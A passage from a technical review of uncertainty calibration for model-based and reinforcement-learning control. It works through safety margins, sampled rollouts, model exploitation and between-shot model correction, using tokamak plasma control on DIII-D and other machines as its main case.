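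Ignoring the links between errors can also make a controller too cautious. *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024) criticises controllers that prepare for the worst possible error at each step separately. Such a controller may guard against a large upward error followed by a large downward one at nearly the same state, which no plausible function would produce. The paper's method instead draws a number of functions and looks for one sequence of actions that respects the limits under all of them. Its safety guarantee covers infinitely many functions, but a computer can check only a finite number. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) extends the method to give a guarantee for a finite sample.

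### Why shorter time steps make it worse

Many plant models describe a continuous rate of change, which a computer follows in small steps of length h. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, studied the independence assumption in this setting, starting with the equation

dx/dt = −a·x + B,

where a is known and B is an unknown constant with variance β. Every trajectory eventually settles at B/a, so the correct final variance is β/a². If the simulation treats the state and B as independent at every step, the final variance is instead

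(β/a²) · ah/(2 − ah).

With ah = 0.05, each step multiplies x by 0.95, as in the ten-step example, and the predicted standard deviation is 16% of the correct value. Halving the step reduces this to 11%, and cutting it to a tenth of its original length reduces it to 5%. Shorter steps improve the predicted mean, but here they make the uncertainty estimate worse, because the simulation in effect draws a new B at every step and the errors have more chances to cancel.

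The variance calculation omits the covariance between the current state and B. After the first step, a high state is evidence that B is high, so the next step will probably push the state up again. Including this covariance gives the correct variance.

Tokamak models use time steps as short as one millisecond, as in the HL-3 model, so treating the error at each step as independent of the last could be a serious mistake. But Ridderbusch and colleagues caution that shorter steps often come with more frequent measurements. The extra data reduce the model's uncertainty, which may partly hide the problem.

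For more complicated equations, a proposed solver called PULL approximates the Gaussian process by a straight line at each step and keeps track of the covariance with earlier steps. It was tested on a nonlinear equation, using a model fitted to nine data points, against 5,000 sampled functions that were each run from 150 starting values. PULL's spread was close to that of the samples, though slightly too narrow.

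Near a stability limit, the solver can miss one of the ways the plant might evolve. When sampled trajectories started close to an unstable equilibrium, they split into two groups that moved in opposite directions, and PULL can represent only one group. Its standard deviation did rise sharply at first, which could warn an engineer to run the slower sampling method. PULL has so far been worked out only for plants with one state variable.

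### Smooth sampling for neural networks

Gaussian networks need a different remedy, because they give a mean and a σ for each input but no covariance between inputs. An ordinary rollout calculates the next state as

s(t+1) = s(t) + μ(x(t)) + σ(x(t)) · Z(t),

and draws each Z(t) separately from a standard normal distribution. Char and colleagues replace Z(t) with g(x(t)), where g is a smooth random function drawn once per rollout. If g is high in some region, the simulated plant gets a positive error whenever it is there. The function is a sum of B cosines,

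g(x) = √(2/B) · Σ cos(φ_b · x + τ_b),

with random frequencies φ_b and random phases τ_b.

A kernel determines how quickly g varies. Char and colleagues fit it to the network's errors on the recorded data, after dividing each error by its predicted σ. At any single input, g(x) still has approximately a standard normal distribution, so the one-step predictions and their calibration don't change. The method can be added to an already trained network and takes much less computation than a full Gaussian process. However, it draws a separate function for each state variable, so it doesn't add any correlation between errors in different variables.

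The fusion test used the simple energy equations from Chung's thesis, with an extra term that made the energy respond gradually. The state consisted of only β_N, its rate of change and the heating power. At each step the policy could raise or lower the power. It earned more reward the closer β_N was to 2.2, but crossing 2.2 ended the run with a penalty of 100. The training data consisted of five trajectories in which a conventional controller held β_N well below this limit. To score well, the policy therefore had to operate near the limit, where the model had little training data.

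Char and colleagues trained five networks and corrected each network's σ with a constant factor. They used the networks to simulate ten-step segments of test data with the recorded actions, and compared the simulated intervals with what happened. Some test data came from the same conventional controller as the training data, and some from an expert policy that ran closer to the limit. The table gives the average miscalibration over the ten steps, with the part due to overconfidence in brackets.

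| Model | Familiar data | Expert-policy data |
|---|---|---|
| One network, independent errors | 0.22 (0.22) | 0.35 (0.35) |
| One network, smooth sampling | 0.10 (0.08) | 0.27 (0.26) |
| Ensemble, independent errors | 0.13 (0.03) | 0.18 (0.16) |
| Ensemble, smooth sampling | 0.17 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.14) |

For a single network on familiar data, smooth sampling cut the miscalibration from 0.22 to 0.10. All of the original miscalibration was overconfidence, as the ten-step example suggests. On the expert's data, the single network stayed badly overconfident even with smooth sampling, because making errors persist cannot help much if σ is too small to begin with.

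Smooth sampling raised the ensemble's miscalibration on familiar data from 0.13 to 0.17. The ensemble's intervals were already mostly too wide, and smooth sampling widened them further. The cart-pole ensemble showed the same effect, with miscalibration rising from 0.23 to 0.29. In a hazardous plant, intervals that are too wide are safer than intervals that are too narrow, but they would reduce performance.

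### Policies trained on smooth samples

Char and colleagues also used the models to train policies, which were recurrent networks and so can adapt to the plant they are controlling. The scores below are averages over five repetitions, scaled so that an expert policy scores 100.

| Model used for training | Fusion | Cart-pole | Mountain ridge, average of three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble without random errors | 66 | 100 | 47 |
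| Ensemble with independent errors | 65 | 100 | 44 |
| Ensemble with smooth sampling | 91 | 99 | 63 |

In the mountain task, an agent must travel along a ridge and stop as close as possible to a cliff. Smooth sampling helped in both tasks that reward running close to a dangerous limit. It made no difference to the final score on the cart-pole, where all the policies did well. In the fusion task, independent errors gave no better policy than leaving out random errors.

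The fusion result for independent errors had a standard error of 13 points across repetitions, so its gap to smooth sampling is only about two standard errors. Smooth sampling's advantage over the ensemble without random errors is much clearer, because that ensemble's standard error was less than 2. Chung writes that smooth sampling kept the final fusion policy from crossing the limit, but the scores combine closeness to the limit with the penalty for crossing it, so they don't show how often the limit was crossed.

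Better calibration is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because all the policies were trained with ensembles, and smooth sampling made the fusion ensemble's overall calibration worse on familiar data and only slightly better on the expert's data. Char and colleagues suggest that persistent errors also give a policy something to adapt to. Smooth sampling, unlike sampling errors independently at each step, produces many simulated plants that respond a little too strongly for a whole run, and the policy can learn to recognise them from the first few steps and adjust.

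Making the policies more cautious in general did not work as a substitute, at least on the mountain ridge. All of them already received a penalty for entering states where the model was uncertain. Quadrupling this penalty left the average score with independent errors almost unchanged, at 43.

The fusion simulator is far simpler than a tokamak. It has three state variables and no sensor noise, and its calibration tests covered ten steps, whereas a DIII-D shot has more than 200. It is also deterministic, which favours smooth sampling. In a real plasma, part of σ reflects turbulence and sensor noise that change from step to step, and making those errors persist would produce intervals that are too wide. *SJEPA* (2026), which combines equations with learned corrections, draws one complete model for each rollout and keeps it throughout, but draws new noise at every step. This requires separating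 the model's errors from noise in the plant, which Gaussian networks do unreliably.

### Keeping one ensemble member or switching

With an ensemble, a simple way to make some errors persist is to use the same member for the whole rollout, so that its particular mistakes continue from step to step. Picking a member at random at every step instead makes the members' mistakes cancel.

Suppose four networks disagree about the next β_N as in the earlier example, with means 0.06 and 0.02 below their average and 0.02 and 0.06 above it, and each has a σ of 0.08. Suppose also that these differences stay the same at every step, that σ is real noise, and that deviations shrink by 5% per step. After ten steps, rollouts that choose a network at random at each step have a standard deviation of 0.24, while rollouts that keep the same network throughout have one of 0.41. A controller that used the first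 kind of rollout to limit risk to 1% would stay 0.55 from the limit. If one of the four networks is right, but nobody knows which, the actual risk at that distance is about 10%.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues defined both options in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), the paper that popularised these ensembles for control. They pointed out that keeping one member for a whole rollout matches the plant, whose true dynamics stay the same. Keeping one member also separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because rollouts with the same member differ only through noise, and the averages for different members differ only because the members disagree.

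In their experiments, however, the method for simulating rollouts made only a minor difference, and the quality of the model mattered much more. This doesn't settle the question for hazardous plants. The controller in the experiments replanned after every step, which limits how far an error can grow, and it chose actions by their average reward. A safety margin depends instead on the rare bad trajectories, which persistent errors affect most.

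Later work has used both options. Char and colleagues kept one member for each simulated run, even when they drew independent errors within that run. *Model-based deep reinforcement learning for accelerated learning from flow simulations* (2024) mostly switched members at every step, but added one rollout from each member alone.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about switching, finding that it makes rollouts spread too widely and that the excess grows with each step. But they compared this spread with the natural variation of a plant whose dynamics are fixed. That variation doesn't include disagreement between models, so any disagreement makes the spread too wide. A controller must also allow for uncertainty about the dynamics, and by that standard switching can make the spread too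 narrow.

Their own method, Infoprop, estimates how much of the spread in predictions comes from disagreement between the networks, removes that part, and stops the rollout when too much error has built up. This produces realistic data for training a policy, and it worked well on standard simulated tasks. Basing safety margins on it would be risky, because it removes the model uncertainty that the margins are meant to cover. Like their later work on disagreement, it also assumes that the networks share no bias.

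Using the same ensemble member at every step doesn't remove a bias that all the members share, and an ensemble of five networks has only five possible sets of persistent mistakes. The errors drawn from each member's σ still change at every step, even where σ mostly reflects a poor fit. Smooth sampling deals with these changing errors, and in the fusion test the ensemble that used it was the least overconfident of the four models. On data from the expert policy, though, even its intervals were mostly too narrow.

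## Turning a predictive distribution into a control action

A controller can turn a predictive distribution into a single action by keeping a safety margin, comparing plans on simulated trajectories, avoiding states where the model is uncertain, or following a policy trained on many versions of the plant. These methods depend on different features of the distribution, so a model that is good enough for one can be dangerous for another.

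| Method | What the controller does | What the distribution must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | Keeps the predicted mean a margin away from the limit | The tail of the quantity that the limit applies to |
| Sampled trajectories | Simulates each plan many times and compares the results | The joint distribution across variables and time steps |
| Uncertainty penalty | Gives up some reward to avoid uncertain states | The ranking of states by likely error, and a steady ratio between uncertainty and error |
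| Training on many models | Follows a policy that has practised on all of them | A range of models that includes one close to the real plant |

Any search among many plans also tends to pick those that the model overrates, like the fusion designs mentioned earlier.

### Chance constraints and safety margins

The margin of 1.645σ in the first β_N example is one case of a general rule. Suppose the model predicts that action a will lead to a value y with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), and that y must stay below a limit L. If the prediction is Gaussian, the probability of crossing the limit is

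P(y > L) = 1 − Φ((L − μ(a)) / σ(a)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The operators want this probability to be at most δ. Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. The requirement then becomes

μ(a) ≤ L − z · σ(a),

so the safety margin is z times the predicted standard deviation. For a 0.1% risk, z is 3.09. For a distribution of any other shape, the predicted (1 − δ)-quantile has to stay below L.

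Since σ depends on the action, a controller can sometimes run closer to the limit by choosing an action with a more certain outcome. With a β_N limit of 3.0 and a 1% allowed risk of exceeding it, the controller must reject an action with a predicted mean of 2.80 and a σ of 0.10, but it can accept one with a mean of 2.85 and a σ of 0.05.

If the true spread is c times the predicted one, the margin covers only z/c true standard deviations. If the margin was meant to keep the risk at 1%, the actual risk is about 6% when c is 1.5 and 12%, as mentioned earlier, when c is 2.

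Underconfidence also sacrifices more fusion power when the risk target is stricter. If the predicted σ is twice the true value of 0.10, a controller with a 1% target aims for a β_N of 2.53 instead of 2.77 and loses about 16% of its fusion power, compared with 11% for a 5% target. Very wide predictions can also leave the controller with no permitted action. It then needs a fallback, and the obvious one in a tokamak, shutting the plasma down, is itself risky.

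### Dividing a risk over several steps

The plant could cross its limit at any time step in a plan. If the operators allow a 1% risk over ten steps, the simplest approach is to allow 0.1% at each step, because the total risk can't exceed the sum of the risks at each step. This raises z from 2.33 to 3.09, so the margin grows by only a third. But the controller now relies on the far tail of the distribution, where underestimating σ by the same percentage multiplies the risk by a larger factor.

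| True spread divided by predicted spread | Risk with a margin for 1% | Risk with a margin for 0.1% | Total risk over ten independent steps, with a margin for 0.1% at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 2% | 18% |
| 2 | 12% | 6% | 47% |

Even with a correct σ, a safety margin will give the wrong risk if the assumed tail has the wrong shape. Suppose the errors follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces large errors more often than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. A margin set for a 1% risk under a Gaussian assumption then gives a risk of 1.5%, which many operators could accept. A margin set for 0.1% gives 0.5%, five times the intended risk.

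Engineers can hardly check such a tail. Out of 1,000 independent held-out cases, about one should lie above a correct 99.9% quantile. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 independent cases with none above the quantile. Dividing a 1% risk equally among the 200 steps of a five-second flat top makes the check harder still, because each step's margin then depends on an event with a probability of 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

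The controller doesn't have to divide the risk evenly among the steps. If a plan comes close to the limit at only two of the ten steps, the controller can allow a risk of nearly 0.5% at each, which reduces the margin there to about 2.6σ.

If the predicted spreads already allow for errors that persist from step to step, dividing the risk among the steps is too cautious, because such errors make the crossings happen together. In the extreme case, where the error is the same number of standard deviations at every step, the total risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. With a σ of 0.10, the unnecessary margin reduces the fusion power by about 5%.

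Calibrating whole trajectories avoids dividing the allowed error rate among the steps. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a method that gives each past trajectory a single score, such as its largest error at any step. Engineers choose in advance how many of the highest scores to exclude, and the next highest sets the width of a tube around the planned trajectory. With 1,000 past trajectories and ten excluded, the tube contains at least 990 of them from start to finish. The controller then needs one 99% quantile instead of a separate 99.9% quantile for each of ten steps, but each trajectory counts as only one case.

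### Planning over sampled trajectories

A controller can also simulate each candidate plan many times, drawing random errors from the model, and count how often the simulated plant crosses a limit. This works for distributions of any shape and for limits on several variables at once. The errors must be correlated correctly across variables and time steps, which calibrating one-step predictions of single variables doesn't guarantee.

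How much the spread matters also depends on how the planner scores a plan. Many planners use the average reward over the samples. If the reward is a linear function of the outcome, the spread doesn't affect this average, so a planner using a model with the right mean would choose the same plans even if the model's σ were useless. The spread matters when the reward curves or drops suddenly, for example when crossing a limit subtracts 100 points.

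Estimating small probabilities takes many samples. With 1,000 trajectories, an estimate of a 1% risk has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. With 100 trajectories, a plan with a true risk of 3% has a 5% chance of showing no crossings. If a planner tests 100 such plans with separate samples, about five will show none, even if the model is exactly right. Testing the chosen plan again on fresh samples can reveal this sampling error but not an error in the model, because the fresh samples come from the same model.

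### Penalising uncertain states

In offline reinforcement learning, where a policy practises only on a model learned from recorded data, engineers often lower the reward in uncertain states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where r is the ordinary reward, u measures the model's uncertainty about action a in state s, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The uncertainty is usually the disagreement within an ensemble. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) connects the penalty with robust planning, in which a policy has to do well under the least favourable model in a given set.

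An inaccurate u does less harm in a penalty than in a safety margin. If u is too small by the same factor everywhere, a larger λ compensates. But u must still rank predictions correctly by their true error, and the ratio between u and the true error must not vary much.

An uncertainty estimate can rank predictions correctly by error and still get the size of the error wrong. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) show this with a four-legged robot in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*. They trained policies with different values of λ, the strength of the uncertainty penalty. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the learned model but failed badly on the real dynamics. With λ at 1.0, they did well in both. The team identified the right setting by evaluating the finished policies, which is a poor way to choose λ for a plant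 where such failures are unacceptable.

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) then tested the released model's uncertainty estimates on 20 independent stretches of robot data. The ensemble's disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. But the one-standard-deviation range, which should contain 68% of outcomes, contained 16% after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. To get the right coverage, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step, 31 times over 100 steps and 42 times over 368, so no single λ can correct all three.

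This was partly because the released code simulates trajectories by feeding the average of the five members' predictions back to all of them at every step, so the differences between their predictions never build up. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised coverage over 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. The members also share 89% of their parameters, which limits how much their predictions can differ.

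Singh could restore the 68% coverage by multiplying the spread by a separate factor for each horizon, but the range of two standard deviations still contained only 84% of outcomes over 100 steps instead of 95%. An engineer could reasonably use this model to steer a policy away from states where its predictions are uncertain, but not to set a margin for a 1% risk. The study covers one robot and one way of walking, and Singh trained no policies, so it doesn't show how much harm the wrong scale does in practice.

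A large enough reward can also outweigh a penalty, and better estimates would not prevent this. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that a penalised policy for image-based control still failed often, especially in the harder setting. Without a penalty, the policy did nothing useful, because training had overestimated the value of its actions. A safety filter, which overrides actions that could lead to failure or to unfamiliar states, kept the system safer than the penalty did.

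Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a similar filter. They train it on simulated trajectories, counting a trajectory as a failure when it leaves the region where the model is reliable. They report that it reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures. The filter gives no formal guarantee, and engineers still have to decide how much uncertainty is too much. Researchers have also compared penalised and unpenalised training on DIII-D itself (see the section on real tokamaks).

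### Training a policy on many models

Engineers can train a policy to cope with uncertainty instead of avoiding it. They sample a different version of the plant for each simulated run, for example with a different heating efficiency, and reward the policy for doing well across all versions. Wang and colleagues designed their TCV ramp-downs this way, and Char and colleagues' smooth sampling does something similar by making errors persist throughout each run.

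The benefit depends on whether the policy can react to measurements. Suppose β_N is proportional to the heating command, but the proportionality factor is uncertain by 10%. A fixed schedule with a 5% risk of crossing 3.0 must target an average of 2.58. A policy that estimates the factor to within 2% from the first measurements can target 2.90 at the same risk, which gives about 27% more fusion power.

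This method doesn't need an accurate probability for each outcome, but the real plant has to resemble some of the simulated ones. If the true factor is 30% above average and training only went up to 20% above, nobody knows how the policy will respond. The policy's behaviour is also hard to trace back to the model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy can keep biases from simulated experience even when it no longer uses the model.

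*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues for treating the dynamics model as a random variable, partly because penalties work poorly when the uncertainty estimates are inaccurate. But the engineer then faces the difficulty of getting a good distribution over models.

### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all equally good. The model's estimate for each plan is right on average, with an independent Gaussian error of known standard deviation σ, so its intervals have the correct coverage for every plan. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. Because the plans are equally good, this is the plan the model overrates most, by about 2.5σ on average. With ten plans the average is 1.5σ, and with 1,000 it is 3.2σ. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse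 in 2006.

The same effect can make a safety margin too small. Suppose 100 plans would all push β_N to 3.05, above the limit of 3.0, and the model predicts each peak with an independent Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 0.10. A plan passes the test for a 1% risk if its predicted peak is below 2.77. Each plan has a 0.24% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 21%. With 1,000 plans it is 91%. The margin is correct for a plan chosen in advance, but too small when a search tests many plans and selects one that passes.

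Assuming that errors are independent usually overstates the effect. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because an error shared by all plans doesn't affect which one is chosen. For 100 plans and a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 2.5σ to 1.1σ. Real differences between plans also reduce the overestimate, because the choice then depends partly on how good the plans actually are.

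The problem is worse when some estimates have larger errors than others. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, but ten of them lead to unfamiliar conditions, where the errors are three times as large. The planner then chooses one of those ten about 90% of the time. If it first subtracts 2.33 predicted standard deviations from each estimate, it chooses one of them only about 9% of the time, close to their 10% share of the plans. This is a good argument for margins and penalties, but they only work if the predicted standard deviation is larger in unfamiliar conditions.

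Reinforcement learning researchers call the resulting failure model exploitation. Frauenknecht and colleagues formalise it as an overestimate of the return, the total reward a policy collects. The possible overestimate grows with rollout length and with the worst model error in the region where the policy uses the model. Shorter rollouts reduce the possible overestimate but also make the policy short-sighted.

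*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) instead calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is truly better. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. If policies may change over time without restriction, the only exceptions are models that rank every policy exactly as the real plant does, and cases where all policies are equally good in the plant or in the model. The paper also shows that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a flawed measure of success, but the reverse is not true.

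The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it counts a reversal between two nearly equal policies the same as one between a safe shot and a disruption. The paper therefore defines a version that ignores reversals below a chosen size, and derives how far ahead a planner can look without encountering a larger reversal.

There is less measurement than theory of the gap between predicted and actual returns. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the two for each executed plan. All the planners overestimated the return, by 2.05 to 2.19 points with a ten-step horizon and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30 steps. A planner that combined random sampling with following the model's gradients overestimated no more than sampling alone, although following gradients might be expected to find the model's errors more efficiently. Much of the overestimation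 probably came from the estimate of rewards beyond the horizon, which was deliberately trained to be high.

The classic remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average before choosing. If the true values of the plans vary with standard deviation τ around a mean m, the corrected estimate is

m + (estimate − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the plans are equally good, τ, which measures how much they differ, is zero and all the corrected estimates are the same. The correction requires a realistic estimate of τ, which is hard to get for conditions that no one has tried.

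Engineers can also collect data on the plans that the search prefers. In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma for self-driving cars: a planner that stays within its data can hardly improve on it, but the model's errors mislead a planner that goes outside it. They have weak drivers cause accidents in simulation, train the model on the results, and keep updating it on the planner's own driving. A fusion team could cause failures for training data only in a simulator or on a small machine, and neither behaves quite like a large tokamak.

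### Whether recalibration improves control

Malik and colleagues provided the main early evidence that recalibration helps a planner. In an experiment on ordering perishable goods for a supermarket, they trained a neural network on sales of the 100 most popular items at a chain in Ecuador from January 2014 to May 2016, and tested it on the following three months. Each day the planner drew 5,000 random order sequences for the next five days, estimated the reward of each from 300 samples, and placed the first order of the best sequence. Each wasted item or missed sale reduced the reward by one point.

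| | Original model | Recalibrated model | Rule of thumb (1.5 times expected demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items wasted | 3,148 | 7,466 | 13,699 |
| Sales missed | 17,358 | 9,327 | 11,817 |
| Total cost | 20,506 | 16,793 | 25,516 |

Recalibration reduced the total cost by 18% according to these figures, although the paper's text gives 14%. With the original model, the planner ordered too little. This was a favourable test because a shop's orders don't change the demand for its goods, so the planner, unlike a plasma controller, couldn't steer towards conditions that its model forecast poorly.

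Malik and colleagues recalibrated Chua and colleagues' ensemble after every trial on three simulated control tasks, including the running task mentioned earlier. Over ten repetitions, the recalibrated version did at least as well as the original on all three tasks and clearly better on the running task, where it came close to the best known score after about 180,000 time steps. Because the calibration data included the planner's own trials, the correction reflected the kind of plans that the search tended to select.

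They also tested an algorithm that learns by trying options with a high upper confidence bound, the opposite of keeping a safety margin. Recalibration made no real difference on two artificial datasets, where the model's assumptions were roughly right. It clearly raised the reward on three of four real datasets, from 208 to 604 in the best case.

These results have several limits. In the control tasks, the team recalibrated each output separately because joint recalibration was computationally intractable without approximations, so the method could not correct for dependence between their errors. The planners maximised average reward without a safety limit. The supporting theorem, that a calibrated model gives the true value of a policy, applies to a policy fixed in advance, not to one that a search selected for its high estimated value. Malik and colleagues also note that a miscalibrated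 model may work well if it ranks the actions correctly.

Later results for average reward are less encouraging. *HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) describes a model that predicts its own errors from similar past situations. Across five simulated systems, its average calibration error over long rollouts was 0.046, compared with 0.075 for an ensemble with sampled trajectories. When it replaced the ensemble in the planner of Chua and colleagues, it scored 7,170 on the running task, compared with 7,100 for the ensemble, and the two nearly tied on the other three tasks. An ensemble of networks that output only a single value had scored 3,950 on the running task, so using a probabilistic model improved the score there far more than refining it did. Shahid and Fleming did not measure calibration on the control tasks, and they took the ensemble's scores from Chua and colleagues' 2018 paper.

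Another approach is to calibrate only what the decision depends on. Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, considers controllers whose estimated reward is linear in the forecast. Forecast errors can average to zero over all situations and still bias the estimated reward of the chosen plan, because the plan depends more on the forecast in some situations than in others. The relevant check is whether the errors average to zero when each is weighted by that dependence.

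In a synthetic test, a correction built on this idea reduced costs by 2.6%, but an ordinary correction of the same complexity reduced them by 3.2% and did better in all 200 repetitions. The weighted check is therefore more useful as an audit than as a way to improve control. Its result can also become outdated even if neither the forecaster nor the controller changes. For example, if the plant starts more often from high speeds, the errors may no longer average to zero.

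Applying the same correction to the uncertainty estimates in every state may also limit the benefit. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) reports that adjusting a robot's uncertainty estimates based on its camera images can give safer and more efficient plans than a single global correction.

The closest evidence on safety margins comes from robots that move through crowds. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) gave a model predictive controller a limit on the probability of hitting a pedestrian. They trained four kinds of network to predict pedestrians' movements in four recorded scenes, once with the usual Gaussian loss and once with a loss that also rewards calibration. The second loss improved calibration in 15 of the 16 pairs. Collisions became less frequent in ten pairs and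 more frequent in five, and the average collision rate fell from 15.3% to 12.6%, but the robot's path became longer in 15 pairs.

Three of the five increases in collisions came from one scene with 64 test scenarios, where each increase was only one to three collisions. The new loss also changed the predicted positions, so the improvements can't all be attributed to calibration. In one case, though, calibration is the only apparent explanation. The average position error rose from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, yet collisions fell from about nine to four in 44 scenarios (20% to 9%). The less accurate model had much better calibrated uncertainty, and the robot took a path about 30% longer.

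## Keeping the uncertainty valid while the controller runs

A model can pass every calibration check and still be overconfident a year later, because the checks only cover past outcomes. The controller may take the plant into states that earlier controllers avoided, the machine may change, or its operators may raise the power. Engineers can correct the model as new data arrive, prove error bounds that hold in every state, or set the width of its prediction intervals from past errors.

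### Why calibration lapses

A tokamak can change from one shot to the next. In *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025) list wall repairs, failed heating beams and impurities left over from earlier experiments as causes. The wall also absorbs particles in some shots and releases them in later ones. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is now used.

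Operators deliberately cause a distribution shift when they raise a plant's power. The HL-3 model was trained on plasma currents up to 600,000 amperes. It had no calibration data at 700,000 amperes, and its predictions failed there.

The controller itself can also cause a shift. Its safety margin depends on the model's errors, but those errors depend on which states the controller visits, and therefore on the margin. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this circular dependence makes the margin fail. A state x must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that x changes at a rate equal to the control action u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model gets even the direction of change wrong.

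Suppose engineers collect calibration data with a constant negative action, which happens to push x away from the limit. Every calibration run is safe, and the engineers obtain a margin r that covers the model's error in most of the runs. When x reaches the limit, the new controller must keep the predicted rate of change of x at r or above, so it applies an action of at least r. In the real plant, x then falls below the limit. The model's error is at least 2r, and a larger margin would make x cross the limit faster.

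Few models get the direction of an action's effect wrong everywhere, but an action that helps in ordinary conditions can do harm near a limit. For example, cutting the plasma current quickly can push the plasma towards its density limit. In other cases, a wider safety margin reduces the model's errors because it keeps the plant in states like those in the training data. Engineers often can't tell in advance which will happen.

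### Correcting the model between shots

Retraining a large network after every shot is impractical. Sonker and colleagues had only a few minutes between shots on DIII-D, and one shot adds almost nothing to a network's training data. They therefore left the network unchanged and added a Gaussian process that learns its errors.

They wanted to prevent tearing modes, instabilities in which the magnetic field forms islands that leak energy and can lead to a disruption. Devices called gyrotrons can counteract them by sending microwaves into the plasma, which heat electrons at a chosen depth and drive a current there. The team kept the heating profile constant within each shot and let the algorithm choose a new one for the next:

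1. A recurrent network simulates the shot step by step, and a classifier estimates the chance of a tearing mode at each step. Together they give a predicted time until the instability, t̂(x), where x stands for the heating profile and the target β_N.
2. The Gaussian process uses t̂(x) as its starting guess and corrects it with the results of past shots.
3. The algorithm picks the profile with the best combination of a long predicted time and high uncertainty.
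4. After the shot, the team adds the result to the Gaussian process, using the profile and β_N that the plasma actually had. These can differ from the request, for example when a gyrotron fails.

The corrected prediction is

m(x) = t̂(x) + k*ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ Δ,

where Δ lists the observed times minus the predicted ones, and the other symbols are those of an ordinary Gaussian process. Near past shots, the correction removes most of the network's error. Far from them it fades, and the prediction returns to t̂(x).

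Sonker and colleagues first tested the method on 281 past DIII-D shots, where it chose among profiles that operators had already tried. With every kernel except a linear one, it found stable profiles faster than the network alone or a Gaussian process without the network. The Gaussian process without the network needed more than 500 trials to find good profiles consistently, far more than any experiment could run.

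In the live test, the team had two hours on DIII-D and ran eight shots in a high-performance configuration that is prone to tearing modes. Four stayed free of them. Of 61 similar earlier shots in which operators had chosen the heating by hand, 47 (77%) developed a tearing mode. The average time without a tearing mode rose from 2.4 to 3.3 seconds.

The team acknowledges that eight shots are too few to establish whether the rate of unstable shots fell. If the true rate were still 77%, four or more of the eight shots would be stable about 9% of the time. Two of the first four shots were stable and two of the last four, so the results did not visibly improve as the Gaussian process learned during the session.

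The method also favours uncertain profiles in order to learn about them, whereas a controller with a safety margin would avoid them. That makes sense for an experiment on a machine that can survive a tearing mode. The tests measured how well the algorithm chose profiles, which doesn't show whether its error bars were right.

Those error bars can be too narrow after a sudden change, because they shrink with each new shot even when the shot contradicts the prediction. Suppose the network predicts 4.0 seconds until a tearing mode, with a standard deviation of 1 second for its error, but four shots with the same settings last 2.5 seconds on average. If the noise between shots has a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, the Gaussian process now predicts 2.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.24. Then a wall repair cuts the true time to 1.0 second. After the first shot under the new conditions,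 the Gaussian process still predicts 2.3 seconds, and its standard deviation has fallen to 0.22.

The error bar shrinks because the variance formula depends only on where the past inputs lie. A surprising result therefore shrinks it as much as an expected result at the same input would. An engineer who compared each outcome with its prediction would notice the problem, since the new shot was 2.9 standard deviations from its predicted value, with noise included in the standard deviation.

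Including time as an input reduces the influence of old shots on the model's predictions. Sonker and colleagues tried this and found only a marginal improvement. They suggest that a tokamak's behaviour depends on upgrades, the state of the wall and leftover impurities, which don't change smoothly with time.

### Error bounds that hold in every state

The margins in earlier sections used a factor such as 2.33 for a 1% risk. That factor is right for one Gaussian prediction, chosen in advance. A controller that searches many plans, and tends to select those that the model overrates, needs a band that contains the true response f(x) in every state and at every time:

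μ(x) − β·σ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ μ(x) + β·σ(x) for all x,

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian process that learns from the plant as it runs.

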